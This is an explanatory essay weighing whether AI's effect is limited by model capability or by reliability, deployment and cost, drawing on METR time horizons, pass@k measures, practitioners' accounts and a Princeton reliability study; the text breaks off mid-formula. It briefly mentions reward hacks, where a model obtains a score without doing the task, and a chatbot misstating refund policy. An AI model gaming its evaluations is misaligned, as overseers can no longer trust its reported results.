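# Is AI held back by a lack of intelligence, or by reliability, deployment and the cost of long autonomous work?

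## What the question asks, and the measures it relies on

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what limits its effect on the world. Some think change comes from more capable models, so the next model matters more than any reform in how people use the current one. Others think models can already do much more than people use them for, and that errors in long tasks, slow organisations, human checking and running costs explain the gap. Anyone planning around AI has to take a position, because the first view implies sudden change with every new model and the second implies years of adjustment.

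A typical hypothetical case helps separate the possible limits. A software firm wants a program that exports its customers' invoices. A developer gives the job to an agent, a model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps, with little or no human input between them. Twenty minutes later the agent has a program that runs and passes its tests. A colleague reads the code the next day, a manager approves it, and the firm ships it with the following week's release.

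Four things could have made this fail or slowed it down. The model might lack *intelligence* (or *capability*, the same thing here), which is what it can do on a task at its best. It would then fail however often the developer retried. It might instead lack *reliability*. An agent that gets the export right on Monday and drops the tax column on Tuesday can do the job, but not dependably. *Deployment* covers everything between a finished output and its use, which here means the review, the approval and the wait for a release. The last is *cost*. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how the company's own researchers use agents, the median researcher's usage in October came to $2,400 a day at list prices, which is more than many firms pay a developer for a day's work.

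These limits overlap. The colleague reads the code because agents make mistakes that nobody can see without reading it; TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in OpenAI's experience, assignments that appear finished can need substantial human correction. So the day's wait for review looks like a deployment problem but stems from a reliability problem. Intelligence and reliability are also hard to separate. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. By the definitions above, this is unreliability if the model sometimes reads such requests correctly, and a missing ability if it never does.

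### The marginal test

The *binding constraint* is the input whose increase would raise output most, while increasing the others would add little. The way to find it is to raise one input at a time, hold the rest fixed and see how output changes.

Suppose the firm's agents write 20 changes a week, its reviewers have time to read 10, and half of what they read is fit to release. The firm ships 5 changes a week. Double the number the agents write and it still ships 5, an instance of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law: the part that nobody speeds up limits the speed-up of the whole. Make the agents free to run and it ships 5. Raise the fit share from 50% to 80% and it ships 8. Double the reviewers' hours and it ships 10. Review is the binding constraint, at least for increases of these sizes. (Whether doubling the review hours is a fair match for a rise from 50% to 80% depends on what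 each would cost.)

The test for the dispute as a whole is how much more useful work would get done if models became much more capable and nothing else changed. That last condition is hard to meet, because a more capable model will often make fewer mistakes too, and reviewers who find fewer mistakes may start to read faster. If the reviewers in the example read twice as fast once the fit share reached 80%, the firm would ship 16 changes. One observer would credit the better model with all 11 extra changes, while another would point out that there would have been only 3 without the faster reading.

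"AI progress" can also mean either AI's effect on work in general or the pace at which AI itself improves, and the two need separate answers. A hospital that takes three years to approve a diagnostic tool holds back AI's effect on medicine but doesn't delay the next model. AI companies use their own tools, which they already know and don't have to buy, and they can tolerate failures that a bank could not.

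METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. This finding is about how fast models improve, and the index could keep rising without anyone outside Anthropic processing claims or drafting contracts any faster.

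### How METR builds a time horizon

Much of the argument about long tasks relies on one measure, METR's *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR explains how it calculates time horizons on the page where it keeps its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

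METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether they were done successfully. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR then does six independent runs of the model on each task, about a thousand runs in all, using a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and a loop to act in. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, where the model gets the score without doing the task.

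Every task now has a human time and a model success rate. The last step is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also sets out (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI trends). One can write the fitted curve as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $p(t)$ is the predicted chance that the model completes it, and $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. Setting $p=0.8$ gives the 80% horizon, $h/4^{1/\beta}$, which is always the shorter of the two. The curve is a description of the results and offers no reason why agents fail; mathematical models of failure over task length attempt that.

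METR addresses two common misreadings of its time horizons. A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task also doesn't make it longer, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By a long task, METR means something more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

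METR's human times come from contractors who are new to the project behind each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time.

### The latest values, and how much weight they bear

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the 50% horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. That model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, though *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives it as 4 hours. With either figure, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the task by a factor of at least four. If the same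 curve held at higher success rates, and the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the 99% horizon would be somewhere between four and ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could swing the result.

When METR posted the Mythos entry, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the suite was running out of them. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already imprecise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Data on human times for long tasks is also limited. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours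 or more, and it used estimates for the others. The figure of "at least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound, and any growth rate computed from it is mostly guesswork.

METR has since published new capability results, on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that it finds some capabilities still improving exponentially while models remain weaker on tasks of judgment than on coding. One judgment task was to design a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year ago. The bar is presumably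 lower than usefulness. Naam also reports a higher estimate, by Benjamin Todd, that the strongest models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's capability index, not from tests on tasks of that length.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks. The reanalysis could not test this because METR has not published the necessary data.

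Even if the doubling time is sound, one doubling may be a bigger achievement than another. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated the shape of this relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

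Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, bases his argument partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far about capability, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields as different as self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends there at different absolute levels. His argument is stronger about the amount of real work done, because METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

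Naam tries to measure the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work. He derives 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI from figures the companies released about their own staff's use of AI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length, because an expert who knows the field might finish its tasks up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference leaves a gap of three or four times, which the messiness of the work would have to explain.

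### One success in k tries, or k successes in k

A 50% success rate can describe a model that does half the tasks every time, or one that does every task half the time. The first lacks intelligence for the tasks it misses, while the second lacks reliability on all of them. Two further measures tell these apart. *Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries at a task, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

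$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, with $k=5$, pass@k is $1-0.2^5$, or about 99.97%, and pass^k is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Pass@k is closer to intelligence as defined above, and pass^k is closer to reliability.

Repeated tries at the same task are not independent. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around its 50% horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third are treated as coin flips, pass@k over five tries is about 66% and pass^k is about 34%. Independent coin flips on every task would have given 97% and 3%. Retrying would have helped the agent far less than independence would predict, because it lacked the intelligence for a third of the tasks. Its successes were also much more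 repeatable than a 50% success rate suggests.

Pass@k also overstates an agent's usefulness, because one success in five tries helps only a person who can tell which try succeeded. Where an automatic test can identify it, this takes almost no effort. With no such test in the invoice case, the colleague would have to read five programs.

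## The view that more capable models are what changes practice

Retrying doesn't help with a task that an agent always fails. People who think capability sets the limit believe that much valuable work still consists of such tasks, and that practice changes when a new model can do a whole task instead of parts of it.

Their best-known example is Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla who had dismissed agents as recently as October 2025. In November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, and in December the proportions were reversed. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he called this the biggest change to how he coded in roughly two decades and guessed that a double-digit percentage of engineers were going through something similar. Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes him on his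 blog as writing in late February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". Karpathy credited the models, which he said had become better, more coherent over long tasks and more tenacious.

The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives one of Karpathy's examples. He described a video analysis dashboard to an agent in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished result. He said this would have been a weekend project three months earlier.

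Karpathy had already tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex, its OpenAI counterpart, and had found them unhelpful. Shortly before he changed his mind, a new generation of models came out, including Claude Opus 4.5. The scaffolds probably changed too, so the models may not be the only reason. Easier tasks can't be the whole explanation either. His earlier complaint was about nanochat, a small language-model project of his with unusual code, and a dashboard is much more standard work. But by March 2026 he had built a system in which an agent runs hundreds of experiments on how to train nanochat itself, according to Willison's *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*.

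Dean Ball, one of several enthusiasts quoted in *Claude Codes*, went further than Karpathy. He wrote that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code "is basically AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because anyone could now get custom software made with "quite high reliability".

### How a small improvement produces a jump in use

A jump in use doesn't require a jump in ability. Suppose a task takes a developer $T$ hours by hand. Handing it to an agent takes $c$ hours of the developer's time, for writing instructions and checking the result, and the agent gets the task right with probability $p$. When it fails, the developer does the task by hand after all. The expected time with the agent is

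$$c+(1-p)T$$

which is less than $T$ only if $p>c/T$. For a four-hour task with two hours of instructing and checking, the threshold is a success rate of 50%. At 45% the agent costs the developer 12 minutes per task on average, and at 55% it saves 12 minutes. A developer who always picks the quicker method would go from never using the agent to always using it.

Karpathy's swing from 20% to 80% is therefore good evidence that models crossed a threshold for him, but it doesn't measure how much more work he got done. He described the main effect as doing more things, not doing the same things faster. He could take on projects that had not been worth the effort, and write code that he had lacked the knowledge to write. He usually wouldn't have done these projects without the agent, so whatever it produces for them is extra output. In June 2026, writing about Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5,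 he said his demand for software was growing, and listed dashboards, single-use apps and test suites ten times their former size. Much of this is presumably worth less per hour than the software he would have written anyway.

By the same formula, even with a 100% success rate, the four-hour task still takes the developer two hours, all spent instructing the model and checking its work. A more capable model would then help only if it needed less instruction or checking.

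### Where results are hard to check

Software can make work very easy to check. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used an agent to speed up Liquid, a template engine he created in 2005. The agent ran around 120 automated experiments in two days, using 974 existing unit tests to catch anything it broke and a script to time the result. Lütke reported a 53% improvement in Liquid's benchmark time. Willison thinks the work would have been impossible without the tests. He also notes that Lütke's code contributions were sparse until November 2025 and picked up strongly in December. The timing matches Karpathy's, although a count of contributions measures activity and not its value.

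By contrast, a lawyer who asks an agent for an opinion on an unusual contract may have to redo most of the research to find out whether the opinion is right. In that case $c$ is close to $T$, and no success rate is high enough to justify using the agent if the lawyer still checks its work. The lawyer will use it only once they trust it enough to stop checking, and a model can become much better without the lawyer being able to tell.

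Difficult checking also slows the improvement of models. In November 2025, before his change of habits, Karpathy named verifiability as the best predictor of what AI would automate. A lab can train a model on a task by trial and error if the model can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. Unit tests provide such a score, and he contrasted them with writing, which is much harder to judge. So in fields where results are hard to check, models are likely to improve more slowly and to need a higher success rate before anyone benefits.

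Karpathy gave a further reason in April 2026, saying that labs put most of their people on coding because it is worth a lot to business customers. If this was a large part of the cause, other fields could see a change like the one coding saw in December once labs turn to them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is confident that they will. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 conversation with Patel, he said that training on tasks that can be checked automatically already improves models substantially on tasks that can't. He had a little doubt about planning a mission to Mars, discovering something like CRISPR (a method for editing genes) and writing a novel. He offered no measurements of this improvement, and coding can't provide them, because it is the field where checking is easiest.

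Even in coding, Karpathy didn't think programmers needed more intelligence next. In the January post that described his new habits, he wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", and that their intelligence suddenly felt well ahead of the integrations, tools, knowledge, and organisational workflows and processes around it. Diffusion lagged too, since he put public awareness of the change in the low single digits. He also advised anyone with code that matters to watch the models "like a hawk". A better model set off the change in December, but crossing a threshold in capability can turn something else into the binding constraint.

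### Slow adoption as a sign of missing ability

Most firms get little out of AI agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that outside coding, the models lack the abilities that would make them valuable. He calls the common explanation, that new technology takes a long time to spread, "cope", slang for a comforting excuse.

Patel compares adopting AI to hiring. Firms hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell good candidates from bad and a bad hire is expensive. A model with human abilities would be much less trouble, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy a model it had already vetted. Patel also borrows Steven Byrnes's example of skilled immigrants, who fit into an unfamiliar economy straight away, so an AI with the same skills should too. Patel argues that firms would spend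 trillions of dollars a year on models that could do what knowledge workers do, and he put the labs' revenue four orders of magnitude below that.

Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. In June 2025 he gave this as his reason for expecting slower progress than many of his guests did, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh on slow AI take-off* (2025) quotes a passage in which he describes spending over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast and asking models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and write essays with him. He rated them 5 out of 10 and said they did not improve with feedback the way a human who started at 5 would.

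The December essay also describes a biologist who told Patel that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objects that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. He argues that employers value people because nobody has to build a training process for each task.

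The revenue figure is weak support for this. Patel himself expects competition between labs to stay fierce, so a model that could do a $100,000 job would probably sell for close to the cost of running it. Revenue could then stay far below the wage bill even if the model were doing the work.

The comparison with hiring has a different problem. Firms already have contracts, payrolls, references and managers who know how to correct a colleague, and the law is fairly clear about who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. Firms have few equivalents for agents. If a firm hires a person in a month but takes a year to approve an agent, the delay may be due to a missing procedure rather than any shortcoming in the agent.

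The marginal test can help to separate missing ability from slow institutions. Karpathy's case comes close to one: he got new models, had no procurement department to persuade and changed his habits within weeks. Amodei, in the February interview with Patel, described the opposite comparison. Claude Code is as easy for a developer at a large company to set up as for one at a startup, yet startups adopt it many months earlier. The large company has to get it through legal, security and compliance reviews. Its leaders have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, explain this to the managers below them and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. The model is the same in both places, so most of the delay must come from the company. (Large companies may also have older code that agents handle less well, and Amodei has a product to sell.)

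Patel's best evidence is his own podcast. Institutional barriers explain very little there, because he wanted the tools to work and needed nobody's permission to use them, yet he still hires people. By February 2026 he rated models at perhaps 7 out of 10 on picking clips, and this made no difference to his hiring. The ratings are casual, but they are close to a test of the marginal effect of better models on one small business, because the models improved and nothing else changed.

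That result is hard to reconcile with the expectation that the next model will transform practice. Patel agrees that models still lack the necessary ability, but he doesn't agree that the improvements labs are making will supply it. He writes that models are becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. He admits that if he had seen Gemini 3, Google's late-2025 model, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work.

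Patel attributes the gap to people comparing models with the median worker, in a passage from the crosspost of his *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. In much white-collar work the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value, so a model at the median is worth less than its rank implies. By the same reasoning, models that matched the best people might have an explosive effect. Patel's view is therefore compatible with slow change now and very fast change after some later threshold.

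Amodei doubts that models need to learn on the job as people do. He said that unfamiliarity with a company's code isn't one of the main complaints about Claude Code, because the model reads the code when it starts. A million tokens (word fragments that models process) can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because so much of their knowledge is written down in the code. A video editor who has worked with him for six months has learned his tastes and his audience's, and most of that isn't written anywhere.

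Amodei thought an AI would match such an editor once it could use a computer well, study the old edits and ask the staff questions. He gave this roughly even odds of happening within one to three years. Two months earlier, Patel had written that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. If an AI is doing the editor's job by early 2029, Amodei's estimate will look much better than Patel's.

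### Marginal returns to intelligence

Patel and Amodei agree that current models fall short of general human ability. They differ more on what would happen once models reached it, which Amodei discussed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejected both the view that such a system would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little because data and social factors set the pace. He proposed asking instead about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what timescale.

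He took the idea from economics, and it works like the binding constraint: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. When intelligence is plentiful, he guessed, five other things become scarce or set limits:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals develop at a fixed pace and many experiments have to follow one another
- data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas and too few measurements to choose between them
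- intrinsic complexity, because in a chaotic system even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly
- constraints from humans, including laws, clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits
- physical laws, such as the speed of light

Most of these limits loosen with time. An AI can't make a mouse age faster, but it might develop a cell culture that replaces the mouse, or help improve the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expected these limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first and less later. He applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI, which he thought was likely but would have a smaller effect than people imagine.

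Biology was his main example of high returns to intelligence. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thought more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of them, which points to skill rather than luck or slow experiments. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general method of editing genes. That delay is a fair argument that someone cleverer could have got there sooner. His remark that discoveries often wait years for support from the scientific community is weaker evidence, because a scientist with the right idea but no funding doesn't lack intelligence.

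By February 2026 Amodei was saying much more about diffusion. He described two fast exponentials, one in model capability and a later one in the models' spread through the economy. His evidence for rapid spread was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and cited Amdahl's law to explain why the company had to remove the remaining human steps.

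He was less sure how long the economy would take to catch up. He thought the "country of geniuses" might arrive within one or two years, and trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after that, or conceivably five. He plans Anthropic's spending around this uncertainty. If he bought computing power on the assumption that revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and it came to $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He would have much less reason to limit that spending if he believed that capability alone determined use.

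Amodei's list omits unreliable output and the work of checking it because he defines powerful AI as able to take on tasks lasting weeks and do them "in the way a smart employee would". The list covers what would limit an AI that makes few mistakes. It applies to actual models only if greater intelligence also makes them reliable.

### Whether dependability comes with intelligence

Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, made an early version of that claim to Patel in 2024, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. Patel suggested that agents hadn't taken off because they couldn't stay with a task for hours. Douglas thought the problem was "nines of reliability", meaning the step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% success on each part of a task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 35% of ten-step tasks,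 and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 90%. Douglas expected that the next increase in model size might bring the extra nine, and that agents would then improve suddenly. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, added that abilities which seem to appear overnight have often been improving smoothly, but a pass-or-fail score hides the progress.

A year later Douglas, by then also at Anthropic, had changed his diagnosis. He told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that missing nines were "probably not what's limiting them". Agents could handle very difficult problems that were narrowly defined, he said, but struggled when they lacked context, had to change many files or had to discover what the task was. They did well when they got feedback on whether they were succeeding. Bricken still thought the nines were the problem. Douglas also predicted that between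 the end of 2025 and May 2026 agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer. Karpathy's experience in December fits this prediction well, although it is one programmer's report.

More intelligent models could become more reliable by correcting more of their mistakes, even if they make just as many at first. If a model gets 10% of its steps wrong but then finds and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, the share of steps it gets right rises from 90% to 99%. Training can produce this sort of behaviour. Karpathy wrote in December 2025 that when labs train models on automatically scored problems, the models learn, without being shown how, to break a problem down and go back and forth over it.

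In January, Karpathy listed faults that models still had. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they failed to ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies. An agent gets an error message when a program won't run, but not when it has misunderstood the request, and the program may pass every test. Karpathy also noticed that simple syntax errors had given way to subtle conceptual ones, like those a hasty junior developer makes. These take a reviewer longer to find, so a better model could make fewer mistakes and still need as much checking as before.

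Amodei also thinks models will become reliable by improving. He told Patel that computer use, where a model operates ordinary software through the screen, was one of the things holding back deployment and had to "pass a point of reliability". As evidence of progress, he recalled scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, rising from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter. A single success rate doesn't show whether the model fails on the same tasks each time. If a model handling an office's expense claims always failed on foreign receipts, the office could give those to a person, but if it failed on different claims every day, someone would have to check them all.

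## The view that unreliability is the limit

An unreliable agent can still save time when a person checks all its work. If a clerk needs ten minutes to process an expense claim and two minutes to check an agent's work on one, an agent that gets 90% of claims right cuts the clerk's average time per claim to three minutes, including the time spent redoing the wrong ones. Without the clerk's checks, one claim in ten would be wrong and nobody would know which.

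People who see unreliability as the limit think much office work is in this position. They argue that models can already do a large share of it, but firms can't predict when a model will go wrong and so can't use it unsupervised for anything important. Firms would still need the clerk if a model solved harder problems but failed just as unpredictably.

### Assisting and acting alone

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton distinguish augmentation from automation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). A coding assistant augments a programmer, who reads its suggestions before they take effect, so a bad suggestion is only a nuisance. A customer-service chatbot automates, because its answer goes straight to the customer. The group thinks coding assistants could spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers were there to catch them. An agent that succeeds on 90%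 of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be, in their words, "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

One of their examples is Air Canada's chatbot. A customer asked it about discounts for people travelling to a funeral, and it told him he could claim the discount as a refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. He bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot was much weaker than current models, but an airline would presumably be just as liable for a better one's mistakes. An employee who read the answer before it went out might have caught the error.

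Most firms seem to supervise their AI agents closely. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that unreliability will hold AI back for a long time. The essay cites a February 2026 study of agents in real use, which found that 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened and that 93% served people rather than other software. These figures fit the view that firms don't trust agents to work alone, although regulation or habit might also explain the close supervision.

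Rabanser and colleagues cite a worldwide Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying what a model says. But whether unreliability is the binding constraint depends on how much more work people would hand over if AI were reliable, which a survey of concerns can't measure.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy worked on self-driving cars for years. In an October 2025 conversation with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he drew a general lesson from that work, which he called the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability. Reaching 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does each further nine.

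If one nine takes an amount of work $W$, then bringing the failure rate down to $f$ takes

$$W\log_{10}(1/f)$$

Out of every 100 original failures, reaching 90% reliability removes 90, reaching 99% removes another 9, and reaching 99.9% removes fewer than one more. The last step barely raises the success rate, but a service that handles 1,000 requests a day would go from 100 failures a day at 90% to 10 at 99% and 1 at 99.9%. That last reduction may decide whether the service can run without supervision.

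The rule is about the amount of work each nine takes, so the nines will come faster if AI companies put in more effort each year. Jobs also differ in how many nines they need. A self-driving car that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand trips is unacceptable, but an agent that misfiles one document in a thousand probably makes fewer filing errors than the office's staff.

Karpathy blamed more than reliability. When Patel asked about bottlenecks in the same interview, Karpathy said people don't yet give agents the work they would give an employee or intern because agents "just don't work". He mostly blamed missing abilities, saying that agents lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He expected all this to take about a decade to fix. By December he had changed his mind about coding agents, but he was still reviewing their code,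 so he was using them as assistants.

The AI researcher Leo Gao came to a similar view of reliability from using his own software tools. A tool that works 90% of the time feels good when he runs it by hand a few times. But when he automates many jobs, especially with several such tools chained together, he spends so much time fixing failures that the automation isn't worth much. He says that getting to 99% or 99.9% is hard because things break in many odd ways.

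One reply to Gao was that a tool that fails 10% of the time can still be useful if its failures are visible. A program that collects prices from web pages might find the right number on nine pages out of ten and return an obvious error on the tenth, so a person has to look up only that one. Gao answered that effort rises most when a process goes from needing no manual intervention to needing any. Further interventions add less and less effort, because it becomes worthwhile to build tools for handling them or to pass them to somebody else. By this reasoning, cutting failures from 10% to 1% reduces a small firm's effort by much less than a factor of ten, because the firm still needs someone on hand.

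A large firm has less reason to worry about this jump. A company that processes a million claims a year can employ a few people to handle the exceptions, as long as it can identify them. Otherwise, those employees have to check all million claims.

Gao also thinks unreliability makes people overestimate how fast AI is progressing, even if larger models eventually fix it. The most impressive thing a model can do 90% of the time may advance faster than the most impressive thing it can do 99.9% of the time. A developer can pick the best example for a demonstration, but a firm can't limit its work to the tasks the model does well.

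### How the Princeton group measured reliability

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents. Nobody has settled what counts as a failure when an agent reaches the right result in an unsafe way, and there is no fixed list of the requests or conditions an agent will face. They instead identified four concerns that recur in the safety standards of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and devised twelve metrics for them.

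| Dimension | What a reliable agent does | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Copes with changes that shouldn't matter | Accuracy when tools fail; when data formats and tool names change; when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Has confidence that matches its results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
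| Safety | Does little harm when it fails | How often it keeps to the rules; how serious its violations are |

The metrics for predictability are calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. An agent is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose what to check. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

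The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The group reports safety separately because an average could hide disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The Princeton group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. People answer them correctly more than 90% of the time. In the second, τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and changes their bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

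Each agent did every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero for models with that setting. Results still varied between runs, partly because rounding errors depend on how many other requests the server is handling. To test robustness, the researchers injected faults into the tools with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and had another model rewrite each request in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and used a language model to judge violations of the rules.

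*Outcome consistency* is the metric closest to the everyday meaning of reliability. Let $\hat p_t$ be the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which is at most one quarter. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the agent's score on the task:

$$1-\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{1/4}=(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

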